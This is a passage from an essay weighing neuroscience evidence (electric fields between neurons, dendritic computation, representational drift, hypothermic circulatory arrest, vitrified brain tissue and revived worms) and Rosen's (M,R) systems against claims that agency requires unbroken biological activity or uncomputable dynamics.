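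D also comes in degrees, and a positive value means only that a good prediction has to include some of the detail. It doesn't mean that the detail can't be included or that nothing else could have the same coupling, and the scale claim needs something closer to those stronger conclusions.

### What weak electric fields do to neurons

Neurons can affect one another without synapses. When many of them are active together, the currents around them create an electric field, which slightly changes the voltage across nearby membranes. This "ephaptic coupling" is one of Milinkovic and Aru's best examples, because a large-scale pattern affects the cells that produce it. The fields are weak, typically reaching 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm) in the hippocampus during the theta rhythm and about 0.5 mV/mm during the faster gamma rhythm, according to *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain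 Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts*.

Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, tested whether such fields affect neurons. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat cortex and blocked the synapses with drugs, so that any effect had to come from the field. They applied fields of roughly 0.7 to 6 mV/mm, which changed the voltage across a cell's membrane by less than half a millivolt. A resting neuron needs about 25 millivolts to fire, so the fields never triggered a spike by themselves. But when the researchers injected current to make the cells fire a few times a second, the fields changed the timing of the spikes, though not their number.

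A small voltage can have this effect because a neuron often approaches its threshold slowly. If its input takes 100 milliseconds to raise the voltage by the 10 millivolts it needs, an extra half a millivolt brings the spike forward by:

0.5 mV ÷ (10 mV / 100 ms) = 5 ms

The shift was reliable but modest. The researchers scored how consistently spikes fell at the same point in the field's cycle, from 0 for no preference to 1 for perfect agreement. At one cycle a second, the score was 0.046 with the weakest field and 0.145 with the strongest. Faster fields had less effect. At 30 cycles a second, the field had to reach about 5.6 mV/mm for the shift to be statistically significant.

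*Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity* (Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to human cortical cells and several kinds of mouse neuron. Fields of about 1 to 2 mV/mm again changed the timing of spikes without changing their rate. Excitatory cells followed both slow fields and fields that cycled 140 times a second, which is faster than the earlier experiment would suggest. Two classes of inhibitory cell followed mainly the fast fields. A field's effect therefore depends on the ion channels of the cell it reaches, which is the kind of link between scales that Milinkovic and Aru have in mind.

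Both experiments used artificial fields, but Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, tested the fields that brain tissue produces itself. They cut slices of visual cortex in two, so that no synapses connected the halves, and left the halves touching. Each half kept producing slow waves of activity, about one every four seconds. When the researchers sped up or slowed down the waves on one side with tiny puffs of a neurotransmitter, the rhythm on the other side shifted in the same direction in 10 of 16 slices, usually after several seconds. The signal also crossed a Teflon barrier, which rules out leaking chemicals as its cause. When they turned one half upside down, so that the layers no longer lined up, the rhythm on one side stopped following the other, although they tried this in only a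 few slices.

Results from living brains are more mixed. In the clearest case, Norton, Lackey and colleagues (2025) found in *Structural and functional evidence for ephaptic control of Purkinje cell spike timing* that about 50 small neurons in the cerebellum wrap their fibres around the start of each large Purkinje cell's axon. When these neurons fire together, their field briefly inhibits the Purkinje cell, which gives them precise control over its timing. For the cortex, the 2021 review *Toward integrative approaches to study the causal role of neural oscillations* reports that neurons in awake monkeys followed applied fields weaker than 0.5 mV/mm. But in anaesthetised rodents, fields below 1 mV/mm may have been too weak to have this effect, and in some patients, brain rhythms didn't follow the stimulation. MIT News' *Brain networks encoding memory come together via electric fields* describes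 a memory study in which the field appeared to drive the neurons, but the researchers inferred this from recordings and didn't change the field to test it.

In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues tried to disturb the brain's electric field by putting gold foil and metal pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. The animals could still see normally, and interest in fields faded for decades. Hunt and MacIver (2026), who think fields are central to consciousness, reply in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* that the metal would not have disrupted the fields that matter. If they are right, we can conclude little from the experiment either way.

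There is good evidence that electric fields shift the timing of spikes, often by a few milliseconds. This could matter a great deal where timing is critical, as in the cerebellum. But nobody has shown that losing the fields would seriously impair an animal's decisions.

### How much can one dendrite do?

In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. The inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, which in this model are just cables. Real dendrites contain ion channels that can amplify signals and produce local spikes.

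Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser showed in *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences in Cortical Neurons* (2010) that a single dendritic branch can respond to the order of its inputs. They used a laser to activate a row of synapses one after another. The same synapses produced a larger response when the sequence ran towards the cell body than when it ran away. Spencer Smith and colleagues, in *Dendritic Spikes Enhance Stimulus Selectivity in Cortical Neurons in Vivo* (2013), recorded from dendrites while mice looked at patterns of stripes. Stripes at certain angles set off bursts of dendritic spikes. Suppressing these spikes within a cell made its output less selective for the angle. So channels in a branch a few thousandths of a millimetre wide affect how well a neuron distinguishes things in the outside world.

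Human dendrites may do something stranger. Albert Gidon and colleagues studied tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, in *Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons* (2020). They found dendritic spikes that were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. In a model, this let one neuron compute "exclusive or", which means responding to input A alone or to input B alone but not to both together. A neuron that simply adds can't do this. Suppose the inputs contribute a and b, and the neuron fires if the total is above a threshold θ, which is not negative (otherwise the neuron would fire with no input). It would then need:

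a > θ, b > θ, but a + b ≤ θ

The first two conditions make a + b greater than 2θ, so the third can't hold.

These findings refute the view that a brain model can always treat neurons as simple adders, but they don't show that a richer model would fail. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one rat neuron to the millisecond. A good match required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated dendrites, a single hidden layer was enough. It is fair to conclude both that a neuron is far more complicated than people thought and that an ordinary artificial network can do what it does. However, the target was itself a simulation, so the network couldn't reproduce anything the simulation had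 left out.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, set two tests for claims that consciousness requires a biological feature. Defenders have to show that the feature is unique to biology and that it matters for consciousness. Addition, for example, depends on biological features when a person does it, but a calculator adds without them. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way dendrites combine their inputs, but nobody has shown that the parts of this process that matter for consciousness can't exist in another material. The same tests apply to agency. Dendrites clearly contribute to what an animal does, which is some evidence that they matter for agency, but nobody has shown that what they contribute is unique to biology.

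### New parts for old synapses

The brain also rebuilds itself as it works, and much faster than most people would guess. Laurie Cohen and colleagues measured how quickly cultured rat neurons replace their synaptic proteins, in *Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* (2013). Typical half-lives were two to five days. At a half-life of four days, the fraction of the original molecules left after t days is:

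2^(−t/4)

After 30 days, about half a per cent of the original protein remains. Some proteins last much longer, and turnover is probably slower in a living brain than in a dish. But few of the molecules at a typical synapse are as old as the memories that may depend on it.

Whole connections come and go too. Many excitatory synapses sit on small bumps called spines. In *Impermanence of Dendritic Spines in Live Adult CA1 Hippocampus* (2015), Alessio Attardo, James Fitzgerald and Mark Schnitzer tracked spines in the hippocampus of living mice and estimated an average lifetime of one to two weeks. If spines vanish at random with an average lifetime of ten days, only about 5 per cent of today's spines will remain in a month. Many spines in other parts of the cortex last for months, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole brain.

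So much change could easily leave a network silent or overexcited, but neurons can compensate. In *Activity-dependent Scaling of Quantal Amplitude in Neocortical Neurons* (1998), Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured rat neurons for two days. The cells strengthened their synapses, and the typical synaptic current nearly doubled. The synapses seemed to strengthen by a common factor, so strengths of 1, 2 and 4 would become about 2, 4 and 8. This makes the cell more sensitive while preserving the relative differences between its synapses, and those differences may store what it has learned.

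Adjustments like this, which biologists call homeostatic plasticity, also happen in living animals. For *Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents* (2013), Keith Hengen and colleagues closed one eye of young rats and followed neurons in the visual cortex. Firing rates had dropped after two days, but they returned to normal over the next day or two while the eye was still closed.

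In *Homeostasis of a Representational Map in the Neocortex* (2025), Takahiro Noda and colleagues tested a harsher disturbance by destroying a small number of sound-responsive neurons in the auditory cortex of mice. This disrupted how the surrounding neurons represented sounds, but the representation recovered over the following days as neurons that had not responded to sounds began to do so. The disruption lasted longer when the researchers destroyed inhibitory neurons instead.

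### The code moves while the behaviour stays put

One might expect an animal that has mastered a task to use the same neurons for it each day. Laura Driscoll and colleagues found otherwise in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex* (2017). Mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which patterns on the walls told them whether to turn left or right. On any one day, each of many neurons in the parietal cortex fired at a particular place in the maze, often only on trials with a particular turn. Over the following weeks, neurons lost their preferred places, gained new ones or dropped out, until the pattern was very different. The mice went on doing the task well. (Earlier work had shown that silencing this region made mice worse at a similar task, so the neurons weren't mere bystanders.)

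Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and its speed varies between brain regions. In *Long-term Dynamics of CA1 Hippocampal Place Codes* (2013), Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed mice in a familiar enclosure and found that only 15 to 25 per cent of the neurons active in one session's map were also active in another's, though these still responded to the same places. In *Representational Drift in Primary Olfactory Cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover and colleagues trained a simple decoder to recognise smells from activity in the mouse olfactory cortex. After 32 days, the same decoder did little better than chance.

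Some apparent drift could come from small changes in what an animal senses or does. In *Hippocampal Representations Drift in Stable Multisensory Environments* (2025), Jason Climer and colleagues controlled for this by putting mice in a virtual world with unchanging sights and smells. The hippocampal map still drifted, although the more excitable neurons were more stable. But not every neural code is always drifting. In *Long-term Stability of Single Neuron Activity in the Motor System* (2022), Kristopher Jensen and colleagues recorded from motor areas of rats performing a learned movement and found that single neurons were stable for weeks, once they allowed for small changes in the movement.

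### Two ways to read drift

Someone who thinks of agents as processes can take drift as strong support. On this view, no fixed pattern in the parietal cortex amounts to the mouse's ability to run the maze. A perfect wiring diagram made in January would be out of date by March, even though the mouse would still run the maze just as well. What lasts, on this view, is the activity of adjusting and compensating, and an agent is an ongoing activity of this kind rather than a fixed structure.

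A functionalist can use the same findings to argue that the particular parts don't matter. The mouse kept its skill through what seems to have been something like Chalmers's replacement of neurons, though with other neurons instead of chips. On this reading, a set of relations lasts. Juan Gallego and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Long-term Stability of Cortical Population Dynamics Underlying Consistent Behavior* (2020). They recorded neurons in monkeys that made the same reaches over periods of up to two years. The recorded neurons changed, but the main patterns of activity across the population were very similar after a mathematical realignment.

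Functionalists already accept that a stored pattern doesn't act, so the disagreement between these readings is over whether the compensation has to continue. Michael Rule and colleagues reanalysed Driscoll's data in *Stable Task Information from an Unstable Neural Population* (2020). They found that a fixed decoder could still read much of the information about the task despite the drift, but that part of the drift steadily made the decoder worse. They calculated that a modest amount of ongoing adjustment would be enough to compensate. So the mouse probably does depend on continual repair, but it needs the repair because its code drifts, which is a problem a system with a stable code wouldn't have.

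Drift also occurs in artificial networks, which makes it weaker evidence for the process view. Kyle Aitken and colleagues compared mouse visual cortex with artificial networks in *The Geometry of Representational Drift in Natural and Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). When they kept training the networks while randomly switching off some units, the networks drifted in a similar way to the cortex, with little change in performance. This suggests some drift is a side effect of continued learning in a noisy system with many equally good solutions.

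Drift is also a problem for scale inseparability, because if a change at one scale alters the entire computation, it is hard to see how a mouse can change so many of its synapses and neurons and still run the maze in the same way. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder found the same kind of tolerance in a small simulated circuit. They tested more than 20 million versions of a network of three model neurons, based on the circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. Over 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, even though their synapses and ion channels differed widely.

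A defender can answer that the large scale stays the same only because the small scales keep adjusting to it, so the stability results from tight coupling. One proposal is that the electric field helps. *Cytoelectric coupling* (2025) cites work by Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller in which fields stay stable while the neurons that produce them drift. This answer preserves the coupling but gives up the strong version of the claim, because if a mouse can swap most of the neurons that take part in a map and keep its skill, the skill depends on only some details of the small scale.

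### Entangled scales and moving bodies

Two scales can be described together even when they are very tightly coupled. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed slightly, people adjusted their steps to the sway, and their steps made it sway more. Engineers had to study the bridge and the walkers together, and then fitted dampers. Neuroscientists can treat neurons and their electric fields in the same way. In the models that *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025) describes, a weak field enters the equations as one more voltage added to those from the synapses. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, go further and compute the inside of the cells, their membranes and the surrounding fluid as one coupled system. Their simulated Purkinje cells gradually synchronized through the field alone.

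A blog post on SelfAwarePatterns adds that a computer's layers exist mainly to help engineers understand and maintain it. Loading a program physically changes the states of the machine's circuits, so in a running computer, too, "the algorithm is always the substrate". This is a good answer to the slogan, but a brain's activity changes its wiring, unlike the activity of a laptop's processor.

The same post reports an objection from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who asked why these features should be essential to consciousness when they don't seem essential to much else the body does, such as controlling movement. The objection applies even more strongly to agency, because controlling movement is a large part of what agents do. The neurons that guide a hand towards a ball have elaborate dendrites, sit in electric fields, replace their proteins and run on a limited energy supply. Some robots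 can also catch a ball, so the presence of these features in the brain doesn't mean that the job requires them.

Milinkovic and Aru accept that digital systems can become more capable, but say that capability isn't all that matters. A defender of the scale claim could likewise say that the robot moves well but doesn't act for itself. But the usual reasons for saying so, such as that its goals come from its designers, support the self-production claim and don't depend on how tightly the robot's scales are coupled.

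## What is left of an agent when its activity stops?

If an agent needs unbroken activity, stopping everything inside it should end it permanently. If it starts up again, whatever it needed to restart must have lasted as structure, because all activity had stopped. Suspension is therefore the most direct test of the process claim, and it may help with the hard case of the frozen bacterium.

It also bears on self-production, because deep cold can stop a cell's metabolism without the decay that Nave's argument relies on.

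The evidence is limited because activity stopped only partly in the people who recovered best, and most of the brain tissue in which it stopped completely could not act before or after.

### Cooling patients until the EEG is silent

Surgeons often have to stop a patient's circulation to repair the arch of the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart. At normal body temperature this would damage the brain within minutes, so the team first cools the patient, typically to about 18 to 20 °C. The procedure is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest.

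Murashita and Pochettino (2016), in *Intraoperative Electroencephalogram-Guided Deep Hypothermia Plus Antegrade and/or Retrograde Cerebral Perfusion*, describe 157 patients who had this kind of surgery. Their policy was to cool patients until the EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, showed no waves, though they had EEG recordings for only 141 patients. After cooling, they stopped the circulation for an average of 28.8 minutes. Four patients died within 30 days and five had strokes. The EEG recovered normally in 135 of the 141.

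The brain still received some blood during this time. When the surgeon replaced part of the arch, the team pumped blood backwards into the brain through the veins. When he replaced the whole arch, they also supplied it through the arteries. Surgeons at Yale usually use neither method. *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ziganshin and Elefteriades, 2013) reports on 394 patients whose brains received no blood for an average of 31 minutes. About 2 per cent died and about 3 per cent had a stroke. The paper also mentions a 78-year-old woman who spelled "Elefteriades" forwards and then backwards at seven o'clock on the morning after her operation.

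Systematic comparisons mostly agree with this anecdote. Chau, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, tested 29 patients before and after surgery with circulatory arrest, and 33 whose surgery didn't require it. The two groups had similar scores. Some mental abilities, including types of memory, got worse in 11 of the 29 and 13 of the 33, which is just under 40 per cent of each group. Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009), in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to patients with mentally demanding jobs. The 29 who replied rated the change in their abilities at 3.01 on average, where 3 meant "not much change", and their spouses or other informants gave almost the same answer. (Sixteen patients didn't reply, and people aren't always good judges of their own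 decline.)

Some evidence points the other way. Reich, Uysal and colleagues (1999), in *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults*, linked arrests of 25 minutes or more to later problems with memory and fine movement. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, found deficits four weeks after surgery in about 40 per cent of patients, even though their arrests had lasted less than 20 minutes. It is hard to blame the arrest for this figure, because it is close to the one Chau and colleagues found in patients who had no arrest, although the two studies may have defined a deficit differently. Hughes and colleagues counted a fall of one standard deviation in any one of five areas as a deficit, and this could sometimes happen by chance. Their patients also had blood flowing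 to the brain throughout, according to AATS's *A multicenter randomized trial compares the neurocognitve outcomes following hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2022).

HealthDay reports that in a smaller trial, Alain Vuylsteke and colleagues randomly assigned 74 patients either to arrests of up to 20 minutes at 20 °C or to a continued blood supply to the brain. The groups performed similarly on cognitive tests 12 weeks later, though nine patients had switched from continued supply to arrest during surgery.

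Most people keep their memories and skills through half an hour of electrical silence in the brain, with some risk of damage. The damage is what one would expect from a shortage of oxygen, so it doesn't suggest that a person's agency depends on unbroken electrical activity.

Aurelia Song, who campaigns for preserving people's brains at the end of life, draws a much stronger conclusion in a post on the forum LessWrong. Since patients recover after their brain activity has been "zeroed out", she argues, "we don't have to preserve dynamic brain activity, only structure". But a flat EEG shows only that large groups of neurons near the scalp have stopped working together, and single cells could still be doing things that it misses. Ziganshin and Elefteriades put the body's metabolic rate at 18 °C at 12 to 25 per cent of normal, so a cooled brain is still using energy and perhaps doing some repairs.

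The EEG may not always stay flat. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, monitored 36 patients and got usable EEG recordings from nine. Three of the nine showed slow "delta" waves while their circulation was stopped, but their recordings were flat in the five minutes before and after. This pattern is strange, and it may be partly interference because there were only a few electrodes on the forehead. During the arrest, the researchers also played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones and showed images on a tablet. None of the patients remembered any of it. Three patients named the right fruits when asked to guess, which Ross and colleagues treat as a possible sign of unconscious learning, although these are among the first fruits anyone would think of.

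Despite these doubts, the brain's large-scale rhythms do disappear during the surgery, along with most of the electric field they produce, and both return when the patient warms up. Some researchers propose that such fields help keep a memory stable while the neurons behind it change. If so, the slower parts of the brain must be able to rebuild the field.

### Brain tissue turned to glass

Researchers can stop activity much more completely in a laboratory. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled brain tissue from adult mice until its molecules could no longer move around. In ordinary freezing, ice crystals tear apart the connections between neurons. Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the water with other chemicals and cooling the tissue so fast that the liquid sets as a glass.

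The procedure for slices went as follows:

1. Cut the brain into slices about a third of a millimetre thick that contain the hippocampus, a region important for memory.
2. Soak the slices in stronger and stronger solutions of the protective chemicals. These are toxic, so the timing and temperature of each step matter.
3. Put the slices on a copper cylinder at −196 °C, which cools them by roughly 130 °C a second.
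4. Store them in liquid nitrogen and then at −150 °C, for between ten minutes and seven days in all.
5. Rewarm them at roughly 80 °C a second, before ice can form, and wash out the chemicals in steps.

After this, neurons fired when the researchers injected current, and signals crossed the synapses. Small synaptic signals appeared spontaneously, as often as in untreated slices. The synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength after intense stimulation that most neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. About an hour after the stimulation, the response at one well-studied type of synapse was 138 per cent of its level before stimulation, compared with 158 per cent in untreated slices. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, it could be real. At another type of synapse, the vitrified slices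 showed more potentiation than the untreated ones.

Recovery was incomplete. Some neurons needed more current to fire, and the vitrified slices used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue. But slices exposed to the chemicals without the deep cold used almost as little oxygen. By this measure, the complete stop added little to the harm done by the chemicals.

German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and kept them at −140 °C for one to eight days. This was much harder, because water and the protective chemicals pass from the blood into the brain at different rates, so brains shrivelled when the chemicals were added or swelled when they were removed. Only about one attempt in three produced usable tissue. When the researchers sliced and tested the hippocampus, its synapses again showed long-term potentiation. German and colleagues acknowledge that these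 results come only from the successful attempts.

The experiment did not revive a whole mouse, and German told BBC Science Focus, in *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, that the work was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". Brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours anyway, so nobody knows how the tissue would have fared over a week. Nobody tested memory or behaviour, and a slice has no behaviour to test. Long-term potentiation shows that synapses can still store something new, but not that they kept what they had stored before. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports a similar result for human tissue, with near-normal electrical activity in rewarmed organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish.

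German and colleagues write that neural activity restarted after the "cessation of all continuous dynamical processes", and that this supports the idea that brain function emerges from brain structure. In other words, the motionless, glassy tissue still had whatever it needed to restart. This seems right, but "structure" here can mean either a pattern that someone could write down, such as a wiring diagram, or the tissue itself, with every protein and membrane still in place. The experiment shows that the tissue itself was enough. It preserved every scale at once, so it doesn't show which scales mattered or whether a description of any of them would be enough.

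### Worms in liquid nitrogen and permafrost

The best evidence on whole animals that stop and then act again comes from worms. Laboratories routinely freeze and revive *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) tested whether the worms would remember anything afterwards. They exposed young worms to almond-scented benzaldehyde, because early exposure makes adult worms more strongly attracted to it. The next day they vitrified some of the worms and kept them in liquid nitrogen for half an hour. They froze others slowly and stored them at −80 °C for two weeks.

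Nearly all the vitrified worms survived, as did about a fifth of the slowly frozen ones. As adults, the survivors moved toward the benzaldehyde about as strongly as trained worms that had never been frozen, and roughly twice as strongly as untrained worms. The result needs some caution, partly because the work was funded by Alcor, an organisation that preserves people at very low temperatures after death. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which shares an author with the worm study, says that the finding "has not been independently replicated". The finding also involves one simple kind of learning, in which a single pair of neurons plays a central part.

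Tran reports in *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory* that worms usually forget a learned smell within two or three hours, but forget it more slowly when researchers chill them on ice. At least for this kind of memory, the worm's activity seems to do more to erase the trace than to maintain it.

Some animals enter cryptobiosis when conditions become too dry or cold, shutting down their metabolism until conditions improve. *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* (2023) describes worms that revived after about 46,000 years, according to radiocarbon dating. A related species from the Namib Desert survived 24 hours in completely dry air, according to *Description of Panagrolaimus namibiensis n. sp.*, which calls cryptobiosis an "ametabolic" state, meaning one without metabolism. It is hard to be sure that metabolism reaches exactly zero, especially in permafrost,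 which is much warmer than liquid nitrogen. But the Siberian worms could not have survived that long at anything like their normal metabolic rate, because they would have run out of food.

Suspended animals still decay. In *Dehydrated Caenorhabditis elegans Stocks Are Resistant to Multiple Freeze-Thaw Cycles*, researchers dried worms, stored them for up to three and a half months and fitted a curve to the share that could still be revived:

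s(t) = s₀e^(−t/τ)

Here s₀ is the share that survives at the start, t is the time in storage and τ sets how slowly survival falls. If τ were 100 days, for example, about 37 per cent of the initial survivors would still be viable after 100 days and about 5 per cent after 300. Survival fell faster at higher temperatures. Nave's view would predict roughly this pattern, since unrepaired parts eventually fail and cold only delays this.

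### What neuroscientists think a motionless brain contains

If a person's memories can survive without activity, they must exist in some physical form, but neuroscientists disagree about which. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details.

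They were much less sure that anyone could read a memory from a brain that isn't doing anything. Asked about a static snapshot that included every biomolecule, 45.6 per cent thought it possible in principle to recover at least one specific memory, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, they most often chose recordings of changing neural activity. They also estimated how likely it was that a brain preserved under ideal conditions, with chemical fixation and cold, would contain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so many of them had fairly definite, conflicting views.

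Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists responded to the survey. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues had funding from CryoDAO, which supports cryopreservation research, and two of the three researchers work for organisations involved in preserving brains or bodies. The specialists' median answer was lower than that of the other neuroscientists, 30 per cent against 50, but this could be chance because so few specialists responded.

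The majority could also be wrong about synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, argue that the evidence for synaptic storage is substantial but not yet conclusive. Song says that synapses physically survive the cooling used in surgery, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that dendritic spines disappear from mature hippocampal neurons in the cold and grow back in the same places when the tissue warms. If so, something other than the spines must store their locations.

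All this is about whether the *same* agent comes back, with its own past and preferences, but some kind of agent could return without its memories. Someone with severe amnesia can still reach for a glass of water because she is thirsty. So an animal that lost every memory in the cold would still be an agent if it looked for food once revived.

### Paused, or gone and back again?

The worms make it hard to maintain that an agent needs uninterrupted activity to persist. If a worm that steers towards food is a minimal agent, then a minimal agent can spend half an hour in liquid nitrogen and then steer again. This point rests on the routine revival of worms, so it would stand even if the memory result failed to replicate. But it concerns "continuous" only in the everyday sense of "without a break". Once the worm is warm, its activity could be smooth in the mathematical sense, so suspension doesn't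 settle the continuity claim.

It is less clear whether the worm was an agent while it was in the nitrogen. It wasn't acting. When rain stops a cricket match, nobody is playing, but most people would say that the match is still on. One could likewise say that the worm was still an agent. The process claim is then false as it stands, because an agent can exist while nothing is happening in it. Or one could say that the agent ceased to exist and a few minutes of warmth brought it back. This keeps the process claim but implies that agents can go in and out of existence.

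Agency is a capacity, which favours the first option, since people keep many capacities while they aren't using them. A swimmer still has the ability to swim while she is asleep. The vitrified worm has its capacity in a weaker sense, because it can't do anything until somebody warms it. But it has that capacity in a stronger sense than the file does, because the worm needs only the right conditions, while the file needs somebody to build a machine or a body that will do what it describes. The remark by Barandiaran and colleagues about a frozen snapshot applies much better to the file than to the worm. Most of what matters in the dispute doesn't depend on which option is right, since both sides can agree that an agent *acts* only while something is happening in it.

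The self-production claim requires a living thing to replace its parts before they fail. Almost nothing fails in a vitrified cell, so for the time being nothing needs replacing, and vitrification is less of a problem for the claim than it might seem. It does weaken Nave's contrast between a cell and the electricity control centre, because a vitrified cell, like the centre in a blackout, keeps its parts and resumes where it left off. She could reply that the cell keeps its parts without rebuilding them only while it is too cold to do anything. Once it is warm enough to act, its parts start to break down and it has to rebuild itself again, whereas the control centre's transistors can last for years at room temperature, whether the power is on or off.

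The results also don't show whether an agent needs living material to resume its activity. A laptop can save its state to disk, shut down and later resume, and an identical laptop could resume from the same saved state. Nobody has transferred the state of a brain or a worm in this way. Every animal that has revived from suspension has done so in its own body, with the same membranes and enzymes as before.

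## Do living dynamics include anything a program cannot compute?

A laptop can resume from a saved file because its program and the saved state determine what it does next. A worm could resume from a file in the same way only if a program could compute what the worm's molecules would do next. If living things do something that no program can compute, a simulated worm would eventually behave differently from a real one, however detailed the file was.

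In 1936 Alan Turing defined exactly what a program can compute. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of rules. A problem is computable if some such machine can solve it, given enough time and tape. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that every general model of computation known so far has the same power. Turing also showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program that uses H to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, so H would be wrong about that program.

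One argument that living things can do more than Turing machines is based on the fact that organisms make themselves. Another is based on the idea that physical quantities have infinitely many decimal places, which a program has to round off.

### Rosen's circle

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen began publishing in 1958 on what he called metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R) systems. The simplest one has three maps, where a map is anything that turns one thing into another:

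B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = β(f)

*Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* explains the symbols in biochemical terms. A is the food, B is what the cell makes from it, and f is the set of enzymes that convert A into B. Enzymes don't last, so the cell needs a second map, Φ, to make new ones out of B. Φ doesn't last either, so a third map, β, renews it. Then β needs renewing, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by letting B also renew Φ.

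Rosen described the result in Aristotle's terms. The material cause of a statue is the marble, and its efficient cause is the sculptor. A cell takes in its material causes from outside, as food, but it has to make all its own efficient causes. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it has this property. The idea is similar, but not identical, to closure of constraints.

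It is odd for B to be both a product and a map. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the third map doesn't follow from the rest of Rosen's scheme and is better treated as a postulate about living things. But simple chemistry can do something similar. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes a model with three foods, S, T and U:

- S and T combine to form ST, with STU as the catalyst.
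- ST and U combine to form STU, with SU as the catalyst.
- S and U combine to form SU, with STU as the catalyst again.

The regress stops because STU does two jobs. The three reactions need only two catalysts, and the system makes both of them.

In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that no mechanism could contain a circle of this kind. By a mechanism he meant a system for which a Turing machine could run every model. He thought one could always take a mechanism apart into independent pieces and recover its behaviour by recombining them. But the parts of an organism get their functions from one another, so taking them apart destroys what one wants to explain. He concluded that an organism must have at least one model that no program can run, so programs might imitate aspects of an organism but could never capture everything it could do.

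Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, say it is uncontroversial that organisms must make their own catalysts. The dispute is over whether it follows that organisms are not computable. That inference depends on the premise that a computable system can always be divided into independent parts, and so can't contain a circle in which each part defines the others.

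### Programs that contain circles

Programmers use circular definitions all the time. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, applied this to Rosen's equations. They used the λ-calculus, a simple programming language that is as powerful as a Turing machine. Any expression in it can be a function, the input to a function, or even the input to itself, so it has no difficulty with a B that is both a product and a map. If B does the work of β, the three equations reduce to one:

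f = [B(f)](B), where B = f(A)

The function f now appears on both sides of the equation, but the λ-calculus has a standard method for solving such equations. Mossio and colleagues found an expression that satisfies Rosen's equations and concluded that a computer can in principle simulate closure to efficient causation.

One simple solution uses a function k that returns k whatever input it receives. Let f, Φ and B all be k. Then f(A) is k, Φ(B) is k and B(f) is k, so all three equations hold and each call finishes at once. k is plainly not alive, and Rosen would also have rejected it because, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains, he required that the circle could close in only one way. But k shows that the circle in the equations isn't enough to stop a program from solving them. It also suggests that the equations leave out most of what makes a cell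 a cell. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, acknowledge a large gap between such mathematical sketches and plausible biological mechanisms.

The chemical model narrows the gap a little. In a computer simulation, it maintained itself even though its catalysts kept breaking down. If it started with too little catalyst, all the reactions stopped.

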